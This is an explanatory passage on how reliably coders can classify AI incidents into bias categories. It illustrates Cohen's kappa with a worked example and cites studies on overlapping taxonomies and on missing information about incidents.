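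Researchers studying the NIST categories would need to decide whether coders could choose more than one. Suppose two coders classify 100 incidents and may choose only one category for each. They agree that 40 are statistical and 20 are human. The remaining 40 resemble the health-care score, and each coder tosses a coin to choose between "systemic" and "statistical". They will agree on about 20 of those, for a total agreement of about 80%.

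Some of that agreement is luck. Each coder labels about 60 incidents statistical, 20 human and 20 systemic, so two people who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree 44% of the time (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2²). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

(0.80 − 0.44)/(1 − 0.44) = 0.64

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. If the coders could mark the 40 mixed incidents as both systemic and statistical, they would agree on all 100. The lower kappa would come entirely from making them choose one category, so it would not measure how well they understood the incidents.

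Real coders would disagree for other reasons too. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently because the available categories overlap and serve different purposes. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, sorts incidents by six mechanisms, including AI failures and failures of human oversight, and a wrongful arrest after a false match could involve both of these.

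Missing information may be a bigger obstacle. *AI for All* (2024) used a decision tree to identify incidents related to diversity and inclusion. More information was needed to classify 80 of 551 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, and 50 of 310 from AIAAIC, a similar collection. Deciding whether an incident concerns diversity and inclusion should be easier than finding out how the bias began.

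Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, point out that outsiders seldom know the exact cause of an AI incident. Outsiders can nearly always tell what a system was for, and in many cases what technology it used, but they must rely on experts to infer the likely technical causes. Someone who knew only which patients the health-care algorithm had selected would have had little chance of classifying its bias correctly. Black patients were more likely than white patients to be selected, and the selections alone would not have shown that the algorithm's label was cost.
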